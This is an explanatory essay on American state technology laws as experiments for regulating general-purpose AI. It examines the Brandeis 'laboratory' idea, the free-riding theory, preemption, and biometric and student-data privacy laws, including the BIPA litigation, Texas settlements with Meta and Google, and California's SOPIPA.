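# State Technology Laws as Experiments for Regulating General-Purpose AI

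## How state laws can serve as policy experiments

State technology laws are American state laws, and some city laws, that govern how companies, schools and employers use digital systems. Over the past two decades they have come to cover fingerprints and face scans, pupils' records, classroom software and the programs employers use to sort job applicants. More recently, several states have adopted very different rules for companies that build general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task and which other firms build into their products. Judges and lawmakers often call such differences a strength of the federal system because states can try different policies and other governments can learn from the results. Scholars usually trace this idea, the laboratory claim, to a 1932 Supreme Court dissent.

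### The Brandeis dissent

In 1925 Oklahoma declared the making and selling of ice a public business and required a licence from a state commission to enter it. The commission could refuse a licence where existing plants already met local demand. The New State Ice Company, which held a licence in Oklahoma City, sued Liebmann, who had begun building a rival plant there without one. In *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the licence rule violated the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to deprive people of liberty or property without due process of law. Justice Sutherland wrote for the majority that ice was an ordinary trade like baking or shoemaking, and that a state could not save arbitrary restrictions on such a trade "merely by calling them experimental".

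Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, and Justice Stone joined him. The country was in the Depression, and some businessmen argued that industries with too many factories would recover only if the state controlled who could enter them. Brandeis did not endorse this theory, and he thought the objections to it were serious. But he wrote that nobody knew whether it was sound, and for that reason he would let legislatures try it. He considered it a happy feature of the federal system that one "courageous State" could, if its people wished, "serve as a laboratory" and test new social and economic policies "without risk to the rest of the country".

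Brandeis claimed only that a state may test a new economic policy if its citizens choose to and the test does not endanger other states, and that judges should therefore hesitate before stopping it. He did not predict that states would run many tests, evaluate them or copy the good ones. He also placed the power to experiment in both "the States and the Nation," so he was not setting the states against the federal government. Golden and Levinson (2024), in *Splitting the Atom of False Scientism in Constitutional Law*, conclude that his target was judicial overreach and that he would have disliked seeing his metaphor turned against national solutions to national problems. The text of the dissent supports that reading. On that reading, his argument applies to courts that block state laws on weak grounds, and it gives much less support to the view that Congress must leave state laws alone.

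### Four conditions

Other governments can learn from a state law only if states adopt different designs, someone enforces each design, someone measures the results, and other governments act on the measurements. The dissent addresses only the freedom to adopt a new design.

State laws vary less than the number of states suggests. Golden and Levinson stress that national pressure groups, pursuing national aims, are behind much of what is called state experimentation, and a group with one model bill has reason to promote it in many legislatures. Even without such groups, states may try the same idea. Cai and Treisman (2007), in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, show in a formal model that uncoordinated governments tend to duplicate one another's experiments because each picks the one that looks most promising.

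An unenforced law tests very little. If no official investigates and no court hears a case, companies may ignore the rule or comply out of caution, and an observer cannot tell whether the mechanism is weak or just unused.

The ice case shows how hard it is to measure a law's effects. The ice company's lawyers told the Court that conditions in the trade had noticeably improved since the 1925 act and asked it to assume that the act was the main cause. Liebmann's lawyers replied that the plants could and should have bought their better machinery before the act. Neither side had a comparison group, so neither could show what would have happened without the law. Wiseman and Owen (2018), in *Federal Laboratories of Democracy*, name three persistent barriers to such measurement: other differences between states that confound the comparison, the work of collecting and analysing data, and the need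 to repeat a trial. Golden and Levinson add that governments often fail to assign policies to places at random, a step that would let researchers separate a policy's effects from other influences.

The last condition is that other governments act on the measurement, which requires more than copying the law. *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?* (Strumpf, 2002) describes a 1931 California trade law that ten other states copied word for word, including two serious typing errors. Those states were clearly watching California, but they probably did not study the law's effects. *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (Karch, 2024) notes that lawmakers may also copy a policy because it won votes elsewhere. Oklahoma's ice law was imitated within four years, when Arkansas passed a similar act in 1929. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld the control of rates but struck down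 the power to keep new competitors out.

### The free-riding objection

The main objection to the laboratory claim is that states have too little reason to go first. The first state pays for drafting, enforcement and lawsuits, and its politicians take the blame if the policy fails. If the policy succeeds, every other state can copy it. Rose-Ackerman (1980), in *Risk Taking and Reelection*, argued that politicians seeking re-election would conduct "few useful experiments" in a system where neighbours share the benefits of a discovery. Galle and Leahy (2009), in *Laboratories of Democracy?*, concluded that states and localities left to themselves innovate "at well below the socially optimal level". They argued that free-riding is worst for policies that are easy to notice, cheap to copy and about equally valuable in most of the country.

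In an example based on Cai and Treisman's model, with invented numbers, two states each choose policies for two years. The old policy is worth 0 a year to voters. A new policy is equally likely to succeed, for a gain of 10 a year, or fail, for a loss of 18 a year. A state on its own expects to lose 4 in the first year (half of 10 minus half of 18). It expects to gain 5 in the second, because it keeps the policy if it succeeds and drops it if it fails. Its expected total is a gain of 1, so it tries the new policy.

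Suppose the neighbour is already trying a different new policy with the same odds. If the state waits and copies a success, it expects to gain 5 and risks nothing. If it also runs its own trial, it expects to lose 4 on that trial but has a three-in-four chance that at least one of the two trials produces a policy worth 10, for an expected net gain of 3.5. The state therefore waits, even though the two states together would gain 7 from two trials and only 6 from one. The temptation to wait grows with the number of states, since each has more neighbours to watch.

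Free-riding halves the number of trials in this example but does not end them. Callander and Harstad (2013), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, make the same observation about real governments, since successful policies exist and some government must have tried them first. They answer the free-riding objection by pointing out that states differ, so a policy that worked in one state may be worth less in another. In the example, if a neighbour's successful policy would bring a state less than two-fifths of the value it has where it was tried, waiting is no longer worthwhile and both states run trials. However, each trial is then less useful to the other state. Callander and Harstad also find that governments in their model choose policies their neighbours will dislike in order to discourage copying, even when this leaves them somewhat worse off themselves.

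Strumpf's reply is more hopeful. When several untested policies are available, a state learns more by trying one that its neighbour has not tried, so states that want to learn from each other may try different designs. This fits technology law fairly well, because a legislature can choose among consent rules, audits, bans and rights to sue.

The theory does not settle how similar states should be for policy experiments to work best. Strumpf finds that a central government innovates more than local ones when the localities are similar. Cheng and Li (2019), in *Laboratories of Democracy*, find that learning is greater under local control when localities are similar. Strumpf assumes that a central government must apply one policy everywhere, while Cheng and Li study politicians who use policy to build a reputation.

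*The Role of Electoral Incentives for Policy Innovation*, a discussion paper on the 1996 US welfare reform, reports that governors who could not run again experimented more than those seeking re-election. This supports Rose-Ackerman's account of why politicians hold back from experimenting. It also shows that how much a state experiments depends a good deal on who is in office.

Governments can also run trials without a federal system. Cai and Treisman cite a 2003 survey that counted well over 100 local pilot schemes run by Britain's central government in five years. Wiseman and Owen describe American federal agents who built research stations in farming regions, tested ways of saving soil and recorded the results. Such programmes usually produce better measurements than a patchwork of state laws, because one body plans the comparison in advance.

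Free-riding probably does the most damage at the evaluation stage. A legislature that passes a privacy law gets the law, and its members get the credit, but if it pays for a careful study of the law, the other forty-nine states can read the report for free. One would therefore expect states to pass many laws and evaluate few of them.

Callander and Harstad argue that a national government could encourage states to experiment if each state expected it to eventually impose a single policy on everyone and wanted its own policy to be the one chosen. They compare this to a tournament. A federal law that cancelled state rules without adopting any of them would not create this incentive.

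### From one sector to another

The claim that states can serve as policy laboratories assumes, as Cai and Treisman state, that a policy that works in one place is more likely to work in another. Golden and Levinson find this assumption awkward for defenders of federalism, because it is unclear why similar states need separate laws or what very different states can learn from each other.

Applying a result from hiring software to general-purpose models requires more inference than applying it to hiring software in another state, because the regulated business also changes. An auditor can count how many applicants a hiring tool accepts and rejects, but a general-purpose model may do tasks as different as drafting a contract and explaining a rash, with no single outcome to count. An employer that scans fingerprints knows whose they are and can ask for consent, whereas a model developer may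 have no contact with the people its model affects. A state can also fine one school supplier without much effect elsewhere, but a developer that changes a model to satisfy one state may change it for the whole country.

Brandeis's claim that a state can experiment without risk to the rest of the country does not hold even in simpler cases. When Colorado legalised the sale of marijuana, buyers could carry it home across the border. Nebraska and Oklahoma tried to sue Colorado in the Supreme Court, which declined to hear the case.

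The findings that can carry over are usually about part of how a law works. For example, a finding that companies respond more to private lawsuits than to a distant official may hold for many kinds of company, but a finding about the right number of days for a notice probably will not.

### Who makes and enforces state law

State legislatures pass statutes, which the governor can sign or veto, and state agencies often write the detailed rules. Cities pass their own laws within the powers their state allows. The usual enforcer is the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, who can investigate a company, negotiate a settlement or ask a court for civil penalties. Some laws assign enforcement to an agency instead.

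A statute may also create a *private right of action*, which lets an affected person sue the violator directly. Without one, a person wronged under that statute can complain to the attorney general, who may not act. The right is most useful when the statute also sets *statutory damages*, a fixed sum the violator owes for each violation or person, without proof of financial loss. If a law sets $1,000 a person and a warehouse scans the faces of 5,000 workers without consent, the warehouse owes $5 million even if no worker lost money. Many lawyers who would turn down one worker's $1,000 claim would take a case for all 5,000.

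AI laws also have to specify which company must comply. The *developer* builds the model or system, and the *deployer* uses it on people. If a software firm sells a résumé-screening program to a hospital, the firm is the developer and the hospital is the deployer. A company that builds its own screening program and uses it is both. The distinction affects which company can comply with a given duty, because the hospital knows whom it rejected and the software firm knows how it trained the program. Most older state technology laws apply mainly to the organisation that uses a system or collects the data, which is one reason to be careful in applying their lessons to developers.

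### Preemption, floors and ceilings

The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. *Preemption* is the displacement of state law by federal law, and it takes three forms.

In *express preemption*, the federal statute says that it overrides state law. If a federal chatbot act barred states from enforcing their own rules on chatbot labels, an Ohio labelling law would have no force. *Field preemption* can occur without an explicit statement. If Congress set up an agency to license, inspect and supervise every voice-cloning service in detail, a court might infer that it had left no room for a state licence. *Conflict preemption* arises when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs Congress's goals. If federal law required hospitals to keep a diagnostic program's records for five years and a state required them to delete those records after one, the state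 rule would give way.

Congress can also choose how much state law to displace. A federal *floor* sets a minimum and lets states be stricter, while a federal *ceiling* prohibits stricter state rules. Suppose federal law requires a chatbot to disclose once in each conversation that it is a machine. Vermont could require a reminder every ten minutes if the federal rule is a floor, but not if it is a ceiling. A floor therefore lets states keep experimenting above the minimum, while a ceiling ends their experiments on that subject.

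### The laws compared

The most useful state laws for testing whether states work as policy laboratories are those that address a similar problem with different mechanisms and have been in force long enough to leave a record. Illinois and Texas both regulate biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans, but they differ in who can sue. Rules on student data and classroom software rely on bans and on the terms under which schools buy products. In hiring, New York City requires bias audits, in which an outside auditor compares how an automated tool treats different demographic groups, while several states have turned to duties of care, notices and rights of appeal. State laws on developers of general-purpose models have the shortest record.

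New York City belongs in the comparison because it required outside audits of hiring software before any state did, and because it has more residents than most states. *Progressive Policy-Making on the Local Level* lists gay rights, campaign finance, climate change and living wages among the areas where local governments acted when states and the federal government could not or would not. A city's policy experiment is more vulnerable than a state's, because both Congress and the state legislature can override it.

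## Who may sue under the biometric privacy laws of Illinois and Texas

Illinois and Texas both forbid companies to collect a person's fingerprint or face scan without notice and consent. In Illinois the person can sue the company, while in Texas only the attorney general can. The two laws are therefore useful for comparing private lawsuits with public enforcement, although they also differ in their penalties and in the form of consent they require.

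### What the Illinois act requires

Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (BIPA, 2008) opens with findings that national companies had chosen Chicago and other places in the state to test finger scans at grocery stores, gas stations and school cafeterias. The legislators noted that a person can replace a stolen Social Security number but not a stolen fingerprint, and that nobody yet knew the full consequences of the technology.

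The act covers retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry, as well as any information that a company derives from them and uses to identify someone. It excludes photographs, signatures, physical descriptions, and scans that hospitals take of patients. It applies to private companies and individuals, but exempts government bodies, financial institutions subject to federal privacy law, and government contractors while they do government work.

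A company that holds biometric data must publish a written policy with a timetable for destroying the data. It must destroy them once they have served their original purpose or within three years of the person's last dealings with the company, whichever comes first. Before collecting data, the company must tell the person in writing that it is collecting or storing them, why, and for how long, and must obtain a written release. An employer may make signing the release a condition of the job, so workers may have little choice about consenting.

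The company may not sell, lease, trade or otherwise profit from the data, even with the person's consent. It may disclose the data only with consent, to complete a financial transaction the person asked for, or where the law or a warrant requires it. It must guard the data with the reasonable care usual in its industry, and at least as carefully as it guards other sensitive information such as account numbers.

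Anyone "aggrieved" by a violation of BIPA can sue. For each violation, a winning plaintiff may recover $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly, or the actual loss if that is larger. The court can also order the company to pay the plaintiff's legal fees and change its conduct. Most disputes over BIPA have been about the terms "aggrieved" and "for each violation".

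### Suing without proof of harm

In 2014, 14-year-old Alexander Rosenbach went on a school trip to the Six Flags amusement park in Gurnee, Illinois, where he had to scan his thumb to collect a season pass his mother had bought online. He came home without any paperwork, and neither of them had signed a release. When she sued on his behalf, Six Flags argued that he had no claim because he had suffered no injury beyond the missing notice and consent. An appellate court agreed and described such violations as merely technical.

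In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entertainment Corporation* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court unanimously held that people can sue under the state's biometric privacy act without proving actual damage. The justices reasoned that when the legislature wanted to require such proof, it wrote the requirement into the statute, as it had in the state's consumer fraud act but not in this one. The act lets any "aggrieved" person sue, and an Illinois precedent from 1913 already treated a person as aggrieved when someone invades a legal right, with or without a financial loss. The justices also thought it was wrong to call such violations merely "technical," because the act gives people the power to refuse, and a company that never asks takes that power away even if the data never leak.

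The justices also argued that the law should deter violations before they cause harm. Private lawsuits are the only means of enforcing BIPA, so plaintiffs who had to wait for an identity theft could sue only after the damage was irreversible. The justices thought compliance "should not be difficult" and would cost little compared with the harm, and that liability without proof of injury gave companies "the strongest possible incentive" to comply. The ruling also made class actions easier to bring, since every member's claim could rest on the same missing form.

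Plaintiffs filed nearly 2,000 BIPA suits between 2017 and February 2023, according to a Reuters count cited in JD Supra's *OFCCP Week in Review* (2023).

### Counting the violations

Latrina Cothron started working for the hamburger chain White Castle in 2004. Soon afterward, the company began requiring employees to scan a fingerprint to open their pay stubs and computers, and an outside vendor checked each scan. By her account, White Castle did not ask for her consent until 2018, ten years after the Illinois act took effect.

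White Castle argued that only the first unlawful scan counted, so Cothron's claim arose in 2008 and she had sued too late. Cothron replied that every scan was a new violation, so her claims over the recent scans were still in time. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, found both readings reasonable and asked the Illinois Supreme Court to choose.

In *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc.* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held by four votes to three that a company violates the state's biometric privacy law each time it scans a person's fingerprint without the required notice and consent. The law forbids a company to collect biometric data "unless it first" gives notice and gets consent, and White Castle argued that these words refer to a single moment. The majority read "first" to mean only that notice and consent must come before collection. It also reasoned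 that a fingerprint system must capture the print at every use to compare it with the stored copy, so each scan is a collection. The majority treated each transmission of the print to White Castle's vendor in the same way.

The ruling preserved old claims and also multiplied them. According to the Insurance Journal's *Illinois Supreme Court* (2023), White Castle estimated that damages for as many as 9,500 current and former employees could exceed $17 billion, or about $1.8 million a person. The majority replied that the legislature had made damages discretionary, so a judge could award less, and that the legislature should address any concern about excessive awards.

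A warehouse with 1,000 workers might use a fingerprint time clock that each worker scans four times a day, at the start and end of the shift and of the lunch break. Over 250 working days a year for five years, the period for which Illinois allows BIPA claims, each worker makes 5,000 scans. If the employer negligently failed to get releases and owes $1,000 per scan, it owes each worker $5 million, or $5 billion in total. If each worker can recover only once, the employer owes $1 million in total for the same failure to collect 1,000 signatures.

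### The 2024 amendment and pending cases

Under an Illinois amendment that took effect on 2 August 2024, a company that repeatedly collects the same biometric data from the same person by the same method commits one violation, for which the person can recover at most once. The same limit applies to repeated disclosures to the same recipient. A worker whose employer both took a fingerprint and sent it to a vendor may still have separate claims for the collection and the disclosure. The amendment also confirmed that an electronic signature counts as a written release, so an employer can collect consent on the time clock's screen.

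The legislators did not specify whether the limit covered lawsuits already filed. Plaintiffs' lawyers saw the risk, and filings surged in the months between the legislature's vote and the governor's signature, according to Beecher Local's *IL biometrics privacy reforms apply to past cases, too* (2026). Duane Morris' *Illinois Federal Court Certifies Interlocutory Appeal To Seventh Circuit* reports that most of the federal trial judges and Illinois state judges who then faced the question held that the old rule still applied to the earlier lawsuits.

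The Seventh Circuit reversed three of those decisions on 1 April 2026, in *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Co.* Reginald Clay alleged that the railway had made him scan his fingerprint about 1,500 times to enter its premises. Limited to one recovery, he can get at most $5,000. If he could recover that amount for each scan, he could get $7.5 million, and one of the companion cases would involve billions of dollars, according to *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively* (Maatman, Ryan and Zmick, 2026).

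Illinois courts apply a new law to pending cases if it changes procedure or remedies, but not if it changes people's substantive rights and duties. The Seventh Circuit put the 2024 amendment in the first group. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) explains that the judges relied on the fact that the legislature had changed the section on damages but not the section on companies' duties. The plaintiffs objected that *Cothron* had already made each scan a separate violation, so the amendment wiped out thousands of violations and millions of dollars of liability. The judges read *Cothron* more narrowly, as a decision about when a claim arises. And because *Cothron* had called damages discretionary, no plaintiff had ever been guaranteed a particular sum.

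The last point is probably the strongest, since a right to whatever damages a judge thinks fit is hard to call vested. Still, *Clay* is a federal court's reading of state law, and Illinois courts may disagree. Illinois appellate courts had not yet ruled when Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* appeared. The law firm also noted that smaller damages may take cases out of the federal courts, which generally hear large class actions only when more than $5 million is at stake. The warehouse case would have qualified at $5 billion but would not at $1 million, so its workers would probably have to sue in state court, where *Clay* is not binding.

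### What companies have paid

The largest settlements have come from consumer technology companies. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million over a feature that recognised faces in users' photographs, and a federal court approved the deal in 2021. Google settled for $100 million, TikTok for $92 million and Snap, the maker of Snapchat, for $35 million, all in 2022.

Trials are rare. In October 2022 a federal jury in Chicago reached the first verdict in a BIPA case. It found that the railway BNSF had recklessly or intentionally violated the law 45,600 times, once for each truck driver whose fingerprints it had taken at the gates of its yards. At $5,000 per violation, the judgment was $228 million. After *Cothron*, the trial judge threw out that sum because damages were discretionary and the jury had not decided their amount. BNSF settled for $75 million before a second trial.

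The 2024 amendment, which limits each person to one recovery, helps employers much more than companies with many customers. It removes nearly all of the exposure employers faced from a few people scanning thousands of times, but consumer companies can still face large claims because their exposure depends on the number of people. Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Affirms Certification Of BIPA Class* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the Seventh Circuit upheld a class of more than 100,000 people who had used Amazon's "virtual try-on" tool. At one recovery each, that class could still seek $100 million for negligence or $500 million for recklessness.

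### A settlement paid in shares

Clearview AI copies photographs from public websites, converts each face into a set of measurements and lets customers upload a picture of a stranger to find other pictures of that person. After *The New York Times* exposed the business in January 2020, people sued in several states, and a federal court in Chicago took over the combined case.

The retired judge who mediated the case attested that Clearview could not afford even tens of millions of dollars, so a victory at trial might have bankrupted the company and left the plaintiffs with almost nothing. The parties agreed instead that the class would receive the equivalent of a 23% stake in Clearview, to be paid if the company went public or another firm bought it. The stake was worth about $51.75 million at Clearview's January 2024 valuation of about $225 million. As a fallback, a court-appointed settlement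 master could, by 30 September 2027, demand 17% of Clearview's revenue from the date of the settlement's final approval.

The settlement divided this money by state. For the same copying of the same kind of photograph, each member living in Illinois received ten shares, each in California, New York or Virginia received five, and each member elsewhere in the country received one. The shares roughly followed the strength of each state's law. Illinois residents could sue for fixed damages under BIPA, while people outside the four named states could claim only that Clearview had unfairly enriched itself at their expense.

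Two members of the nationwide class appealed with help from Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. They complained that the settlement placed no new limits on Clearview and tied victims' compensation to the growth of the business that had harmed them. Biometric Update's *Court rejects deal, reopens Clearview AI lawsuit over biometric data collection* reports that 23 state attorneys general also opposed the settlement.

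On 13 July 2026 the Seventh Circuit vacated the approval in *In re Clearview AI* (2026) because everyone who had approved the deal for the class also belonged to one of the four favoured state groups. No one with only a one-share claim, and no lawyer acting only for such people, had bargained over the split. The judges were also troubled that all eight original class representatives had refused the deal and that the lead lawyers had replaced them with four new ones. They accepted the payment in equity and the lack of new limits on Clearview's conduct. An earlier settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union already barred the company from giving private parties access to its database except in compliance with BIPA.

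The ten-to-one ratio is the closest thing in the record to a measure of what BIPA's right to sue is worth, since it compares the value of claims over the same conduct under different state laws. It is a poor measure, though, because the people whose claims were valued lowest had no one to argue for a higher value. The Seventh Circuit thought the ranking of the claims might well be correct and wrote that equal shares would have been unfair to Illinois residents. The case also shows that fixed damages put little pressure on a company that cannot pay them.

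### Apple Photos

Apple's Photos app, installed on every iPhone, iPad and Mac, finds faces in the user's pictures, crops them and turns them into "faceprints" of 128 numbers, which it uses to sort the pictures by person. Illinois users sued Apple over this in federal court. Young (2026), in *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*, reports that the Seventh Circuit refused to hear Apple's appeal against class certification and puts the exposure at up to $32.5 billion, or $5,000 for each of 6.5 million people.

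In an Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos, Apple concedes that it gave no notice and obtained no written consent. It argues that it "neither collects nor possesses" biometric data, because the faceprints belong to the user and Apple cannot read the encrypted copies on its servers. On 30 September 2026 Judge Nancy Rosenstengel rejected most of Apple's request to end the case before trial. Rijo (2026), in *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos*, explains that she treated the power to lock, move or delete the synced data as control, even if Apple cannot read them. She removed one of the three classes, whose claim rested only on cropped photographs of faces.

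The judge in the Apple case also refused to rule for the plaintiffs. At trial they will have to prove that faceprints are scans of face geometry, that a faceprint can identify a person and that Apple controls the faceprints that never leave the user's device. Samsung has already won a similar case in the Seventh Circuit, which upheld the dismissal of a suit by owners of its phones and tablets because they had not plausibly alleged that Samsung has their data, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit*. Illinois legislators wrote the statute in 2008 with scanners in shops in mind, so they had little reason to ask who holds the data when the customer owns the scanner.

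### The Texas attorney general

Texas passed its Capture or Use of Biometric Identifier Act in 2001, before Illinois passed its law. The Texas act covers nearly the same data: retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints and records of hand or face geometry. A company must inform people and get their consent before capturing such data for a commercial purpose, but the consent need not be in writing. The act also restricts selling or disclosing the data, requires companies to protect it with reasonable care, and generally requires them to destroy it within a year after the purpose for collecting it ends.

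The Texas attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation, five times the Illinois maximum. The office brought no lawsuits under the act for two decades.

Texas filed the first suit in February 2022, against Meta, Facebook's parent company. The state alleged that Facebook had run face recognition on photographs that Texans uploaded, without their informed consent, to suggest whom to tag. Meta agreed in July 2024 to pay $1.4 billion over five years and admitted no wrongdoing.

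Google followed in May 2025 with a $1.375 billion settlement that covered several disputes. One concerned biometric data that the state accused Google of collecting through its photo service, its voice assistant and a home display with a camera. The others concerned the tracking of users' locations and of their browsing in "Incognito" mode. The announcement gave only the total, so the biometric share is unknown.

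The Texas case against Meta can be roughly compared with the earlier Illinois suit over the same feature. The company paid $650 million in Illinois, about $50 per resident, and $1.4 billion in Texas, about $45 per resident. The Illinois plaintiffs sued in 2015, seven years before Texas did. Illinois users who filed a claim received nearly $400 each, whereas the Texas money went to the state. A determined attorney general can evidently get about as much per resident from a very large company as a class action can. But no Texas official has done anything comparable to the Illinois suits over time clocks in restaurants and warehouses, and one office probably could not handle two thousand of them.

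Texas amended the act in 2025 as part of a wider AI statute, effective 1 January 2026. The act no longer applies to biometric data that a company uses to develop or train an AI model, unless someone uses the system to identify a specific individual. It therefore still covers a firm that sells face matching to shops, but not one that trains an image generator on photographs of faces. If a company captures biometric data for training and later uses it for another commercial purpose, the act's rules on possession and destruction apply, along with its penalties.

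The amendment also covers the collection of face data from online photographs, the practice that made Clearview notorious. A photograph's presence on the internet does not count as the person's consent unless that person made it public. BIPA has no exemption for AI training comparable to Texas's, so the two states now differ on what a developer may do as well as on who can sue.

### Washington's narrower law

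Washington passed a third version in 2017. A company may not enter a person's biometric identifier in a database for a commercial purpose unless it gives notice, obtains consent or provides a way to prevent later commercial use. Only the attorney general can enforce this law.

The definitions in Washington's biometric law exclude much of the conduct that led to the Illinois and Texas cases. Data generated from photographs, video or audio recordings do not count as biometric identifiers, so the law probably does not cover Facebook's photo tagging. Security purposes, such as preventing shoplifting, do not count as commercial. The law has produced no settlement comparable to those in the other two states. In 2023 Washington passed a separate act on health data that also covers biometric data and lets consumers sue, but they must show an injury to their business or property.

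| | Illinois | Texas | Washington (2017 law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 2008 | 2001 | 2017 |
| Before collection | Written notice and a written release | Notice and consent in any form | Notice, consent or a way to prevent later commercial use |
| Who can sue | The person affected | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Sum | $1,000 or $5,000, with one recovery for repeated scans | Up to $25,000 a violation | Penalties under the consumer protection act |
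| Who gets the money | Class members and their lawyers | The state | The state |

### Did the laws change what companies do?

The best evidence that private suits deter violations is the timing of companies' changes in practice. By Cothron's account, White Castle ignored BIPA for ten years and began asking for consent in 2018, when suits against employers were multiplying. Facebook shut down its face recognition system in November 2021, about nine months after the court approved the Illinois settlement and before Texas had sued. Meta attributed the decision to public concern and unclear rules, so the lawsuit was at most one cause among several. Clearview gave up its private customers no later than when it settled the civil liberties group's case, which also relied on BIPA.

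Companies have also withheld products or features from Illinois, and sometimes from Texas. Sony did not sell its robot dog Aibo in Illinois because the dog recognises faces. Google turned off face recognition in its Nest doorbell cameras for Illinois customers. In 2018 it did not offer users in Illinois or Texas a feature that matched their selfies with museum portraits, and in 2022 Meta briefly switched off some face filters in both states.

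The Texas examples weaken the claim that only private suits deter companies effectively. Google held back its selfie feature in Texas four years before the state filed its first suit under its biometric act, which suggests that a penalty of $25,000 per violation can deter a large company even when no one is enforcing it. Meta retreated three months after Texas sued. A withheld product is also ambiguous evidence. Google could have shown a consent screen instead, and Illinois residents who wanted the feature lost the choice that their state's act is supposed to protect.

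The most important fact to know is how many ordinary employers and shops in each state ask permission before scanning people's fingerprints or faces, but nobody appears to have measured this. A survey of how employers use biometric time clocks in Illinois and Texas would be more informative than any list of settlements, though it would have to account for the two states' different penalties and consent rules.

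Critics of BIPA say its lawsuits enrich lawyers and punish technical breaches. The first complaint is partly true. The lawyers in the Facebook case received $97.5 million, 15% of the fund, but about 1.6 million people filed claims, and their payments of nearly $400 were large for a privacy case. The complaint fits the Clearview settlement better, because the lead lawyers went ahead even though all eight original class representatives had refused the deal.

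The second complaint depends on how much a missing consent form matters. White Castle's employees knew that they were scanning their fingers, and an employer may lawfully tell a worker to sign or leave. The form changes little for such a worker, so $5 million for its absence is hard to defend. People whose faces Clearview copied did not know it was happening, and notice and the chance to refuse are most of the protection they could have had. BIPA sets the same damages for both cases. The court in *Rosenbach* treated the low cost of compliance as a reason for strict liability, which is a persuasive argument for a fixed sum per person. It does not support multiplying that sum by the number of scans, because a company that overlooks the rule makes one mistake, however many scans follow.

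The amendment and *Clay* removed most of that excess. Experts expect *Clay* to lower settlement values, according to Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026). Maatman and colleagues, whose firm advises companies facing such suits, think it may also reduce new cases. Sidley reports, however, that plaintiffs still file them frequently. A restaurant with 40 workers now risks $40,000 for negligence plus the other side's legal fees. That is still far more than collecting 40 signatures would cost, but it may be too little to interest a lawyer paid a share of the award.

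## Use bans and purchasing rules for student data and classroom software

The biometric laws let a person refuse a scan, but a right to refuse does little to protect students in a classroom. The school chooses the software, the teacher assigns it, and a child whose parent refuses may be unable to do the homework. To protect student data, states have mostly used two other mechanisms. A *use ban* forbids software companies to do certain things with the data, such as selling it, even with consent. A *purchasing rule* forbids schools to hand over data until the company has signed a contract with terms the state prescribes. California's best-known student privacy law is a use ban, New York's is mainly a purchasing rule, and Illinois combines the two.

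### What federal law leaves open

The *Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act* (FERPA, 1974) gives parents the right to see their child's school records, ask for corrections and refuse most disclosures to outsiders. It applies to schools that take federal money but largely not to the companies they hire. A school may share records with a contractor without asking parents if the contractor does work that school staff would otherwise do and the school keeps direct control over how the contractor uses the records. The Department of Education can cut off a school's federal money for violations, which would hurt the pupils most, but it has never done so. The Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that individuals cannot sue under FERPA.

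The *Children's Online Privacy Protection Act* (COPPA, 1998) requires companies to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting a child's personal information if their website or app is aimed at children under 13 or they know that the user is under 13. The act does not protect teenagers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, has long let schools consent in the parents' place if the company uses the data only for education.

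The FTC amended its COPPA rule in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply. Companies now need separate consent before they share a child's data with others for purposes not integral to the service, which the FTC says include training AI. They also may not keep the data indefinitely. The FTC put off a proposal to write the school exception into the rule, so a school's power to consent still rests on informal guidance.

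Many state legislators took up student data privacy because of inBloom, a non-profit organisation that the Gates Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation launched in 2013 with about $100 million. It offered states a shared online store of pupils' records that software companies could use with a school's permission. Its managers said the project complied with FERPA, but this did little to reassure parents who had learned that the store could hold details of disabilities and discipline. States withdrew one after another, although nobody had shown that any data had leaked. In spring 2014 New York's legislature barred the state education department from giving pupils' data to such a service, and inBloom announced in April that it would close.

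### California's use ban

California enacted the *Student Online Personal Information Protection Act* (SOPIPA) in September 2014, and it took effect in January 2016. Its official name is now the K-12 Pupil Online Personal Information Protection Act (KOPIPA), where K-12 means kindergarten through high school. The act binds "operators", which the California Legislature's *SB1177*, the bill as enacted, defines as those who run a website, online service or app that was designed and marketed for K-12 school purposes and that they know is used primarily for those purposes. An operator is bound even without a school contract, according to *Targeted Advertising and SOPIPA* (2016), a guide from the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank. A spelling game that a teacher finds independently is therefore subject to the same bans as a district's gradebook.

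The Future of Privacy Forum's *SOPIPA Curriculum* (2016) lists text messages, search activity, photos, voice recordings and location among the data the act protects. An operator may not show targeted advertising on its service, or anywhere else if the targeting uses information it acquired through the service. It may not sell pupils' information, and it may build a profile of a pupil only for school purposes. It may disclose the information only for reasons the act lists, must keep it reasonably secure, and must delete it if the school asks.

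If a reading app records that a nine-year-old reads slowly, the company may use that information to choose the child's next book, because this serves a school purpose. It may not use the information to advertise tutoring to the family, in the app or on a social network, and it may not sell a tutoring firm a list of slow readers.

SOPIPA has no parental-consent exception to its bans on advertising to pupils and selling their data. The school has already chosen the software, so parents would sign a consent form mostly to keep their child from being left out. A ban also saves the school from collecting and tracking thousands of forms. However, it prevents families from agreeing to uses they might welcome, such as letting a scholarship fund find a promising pupil.

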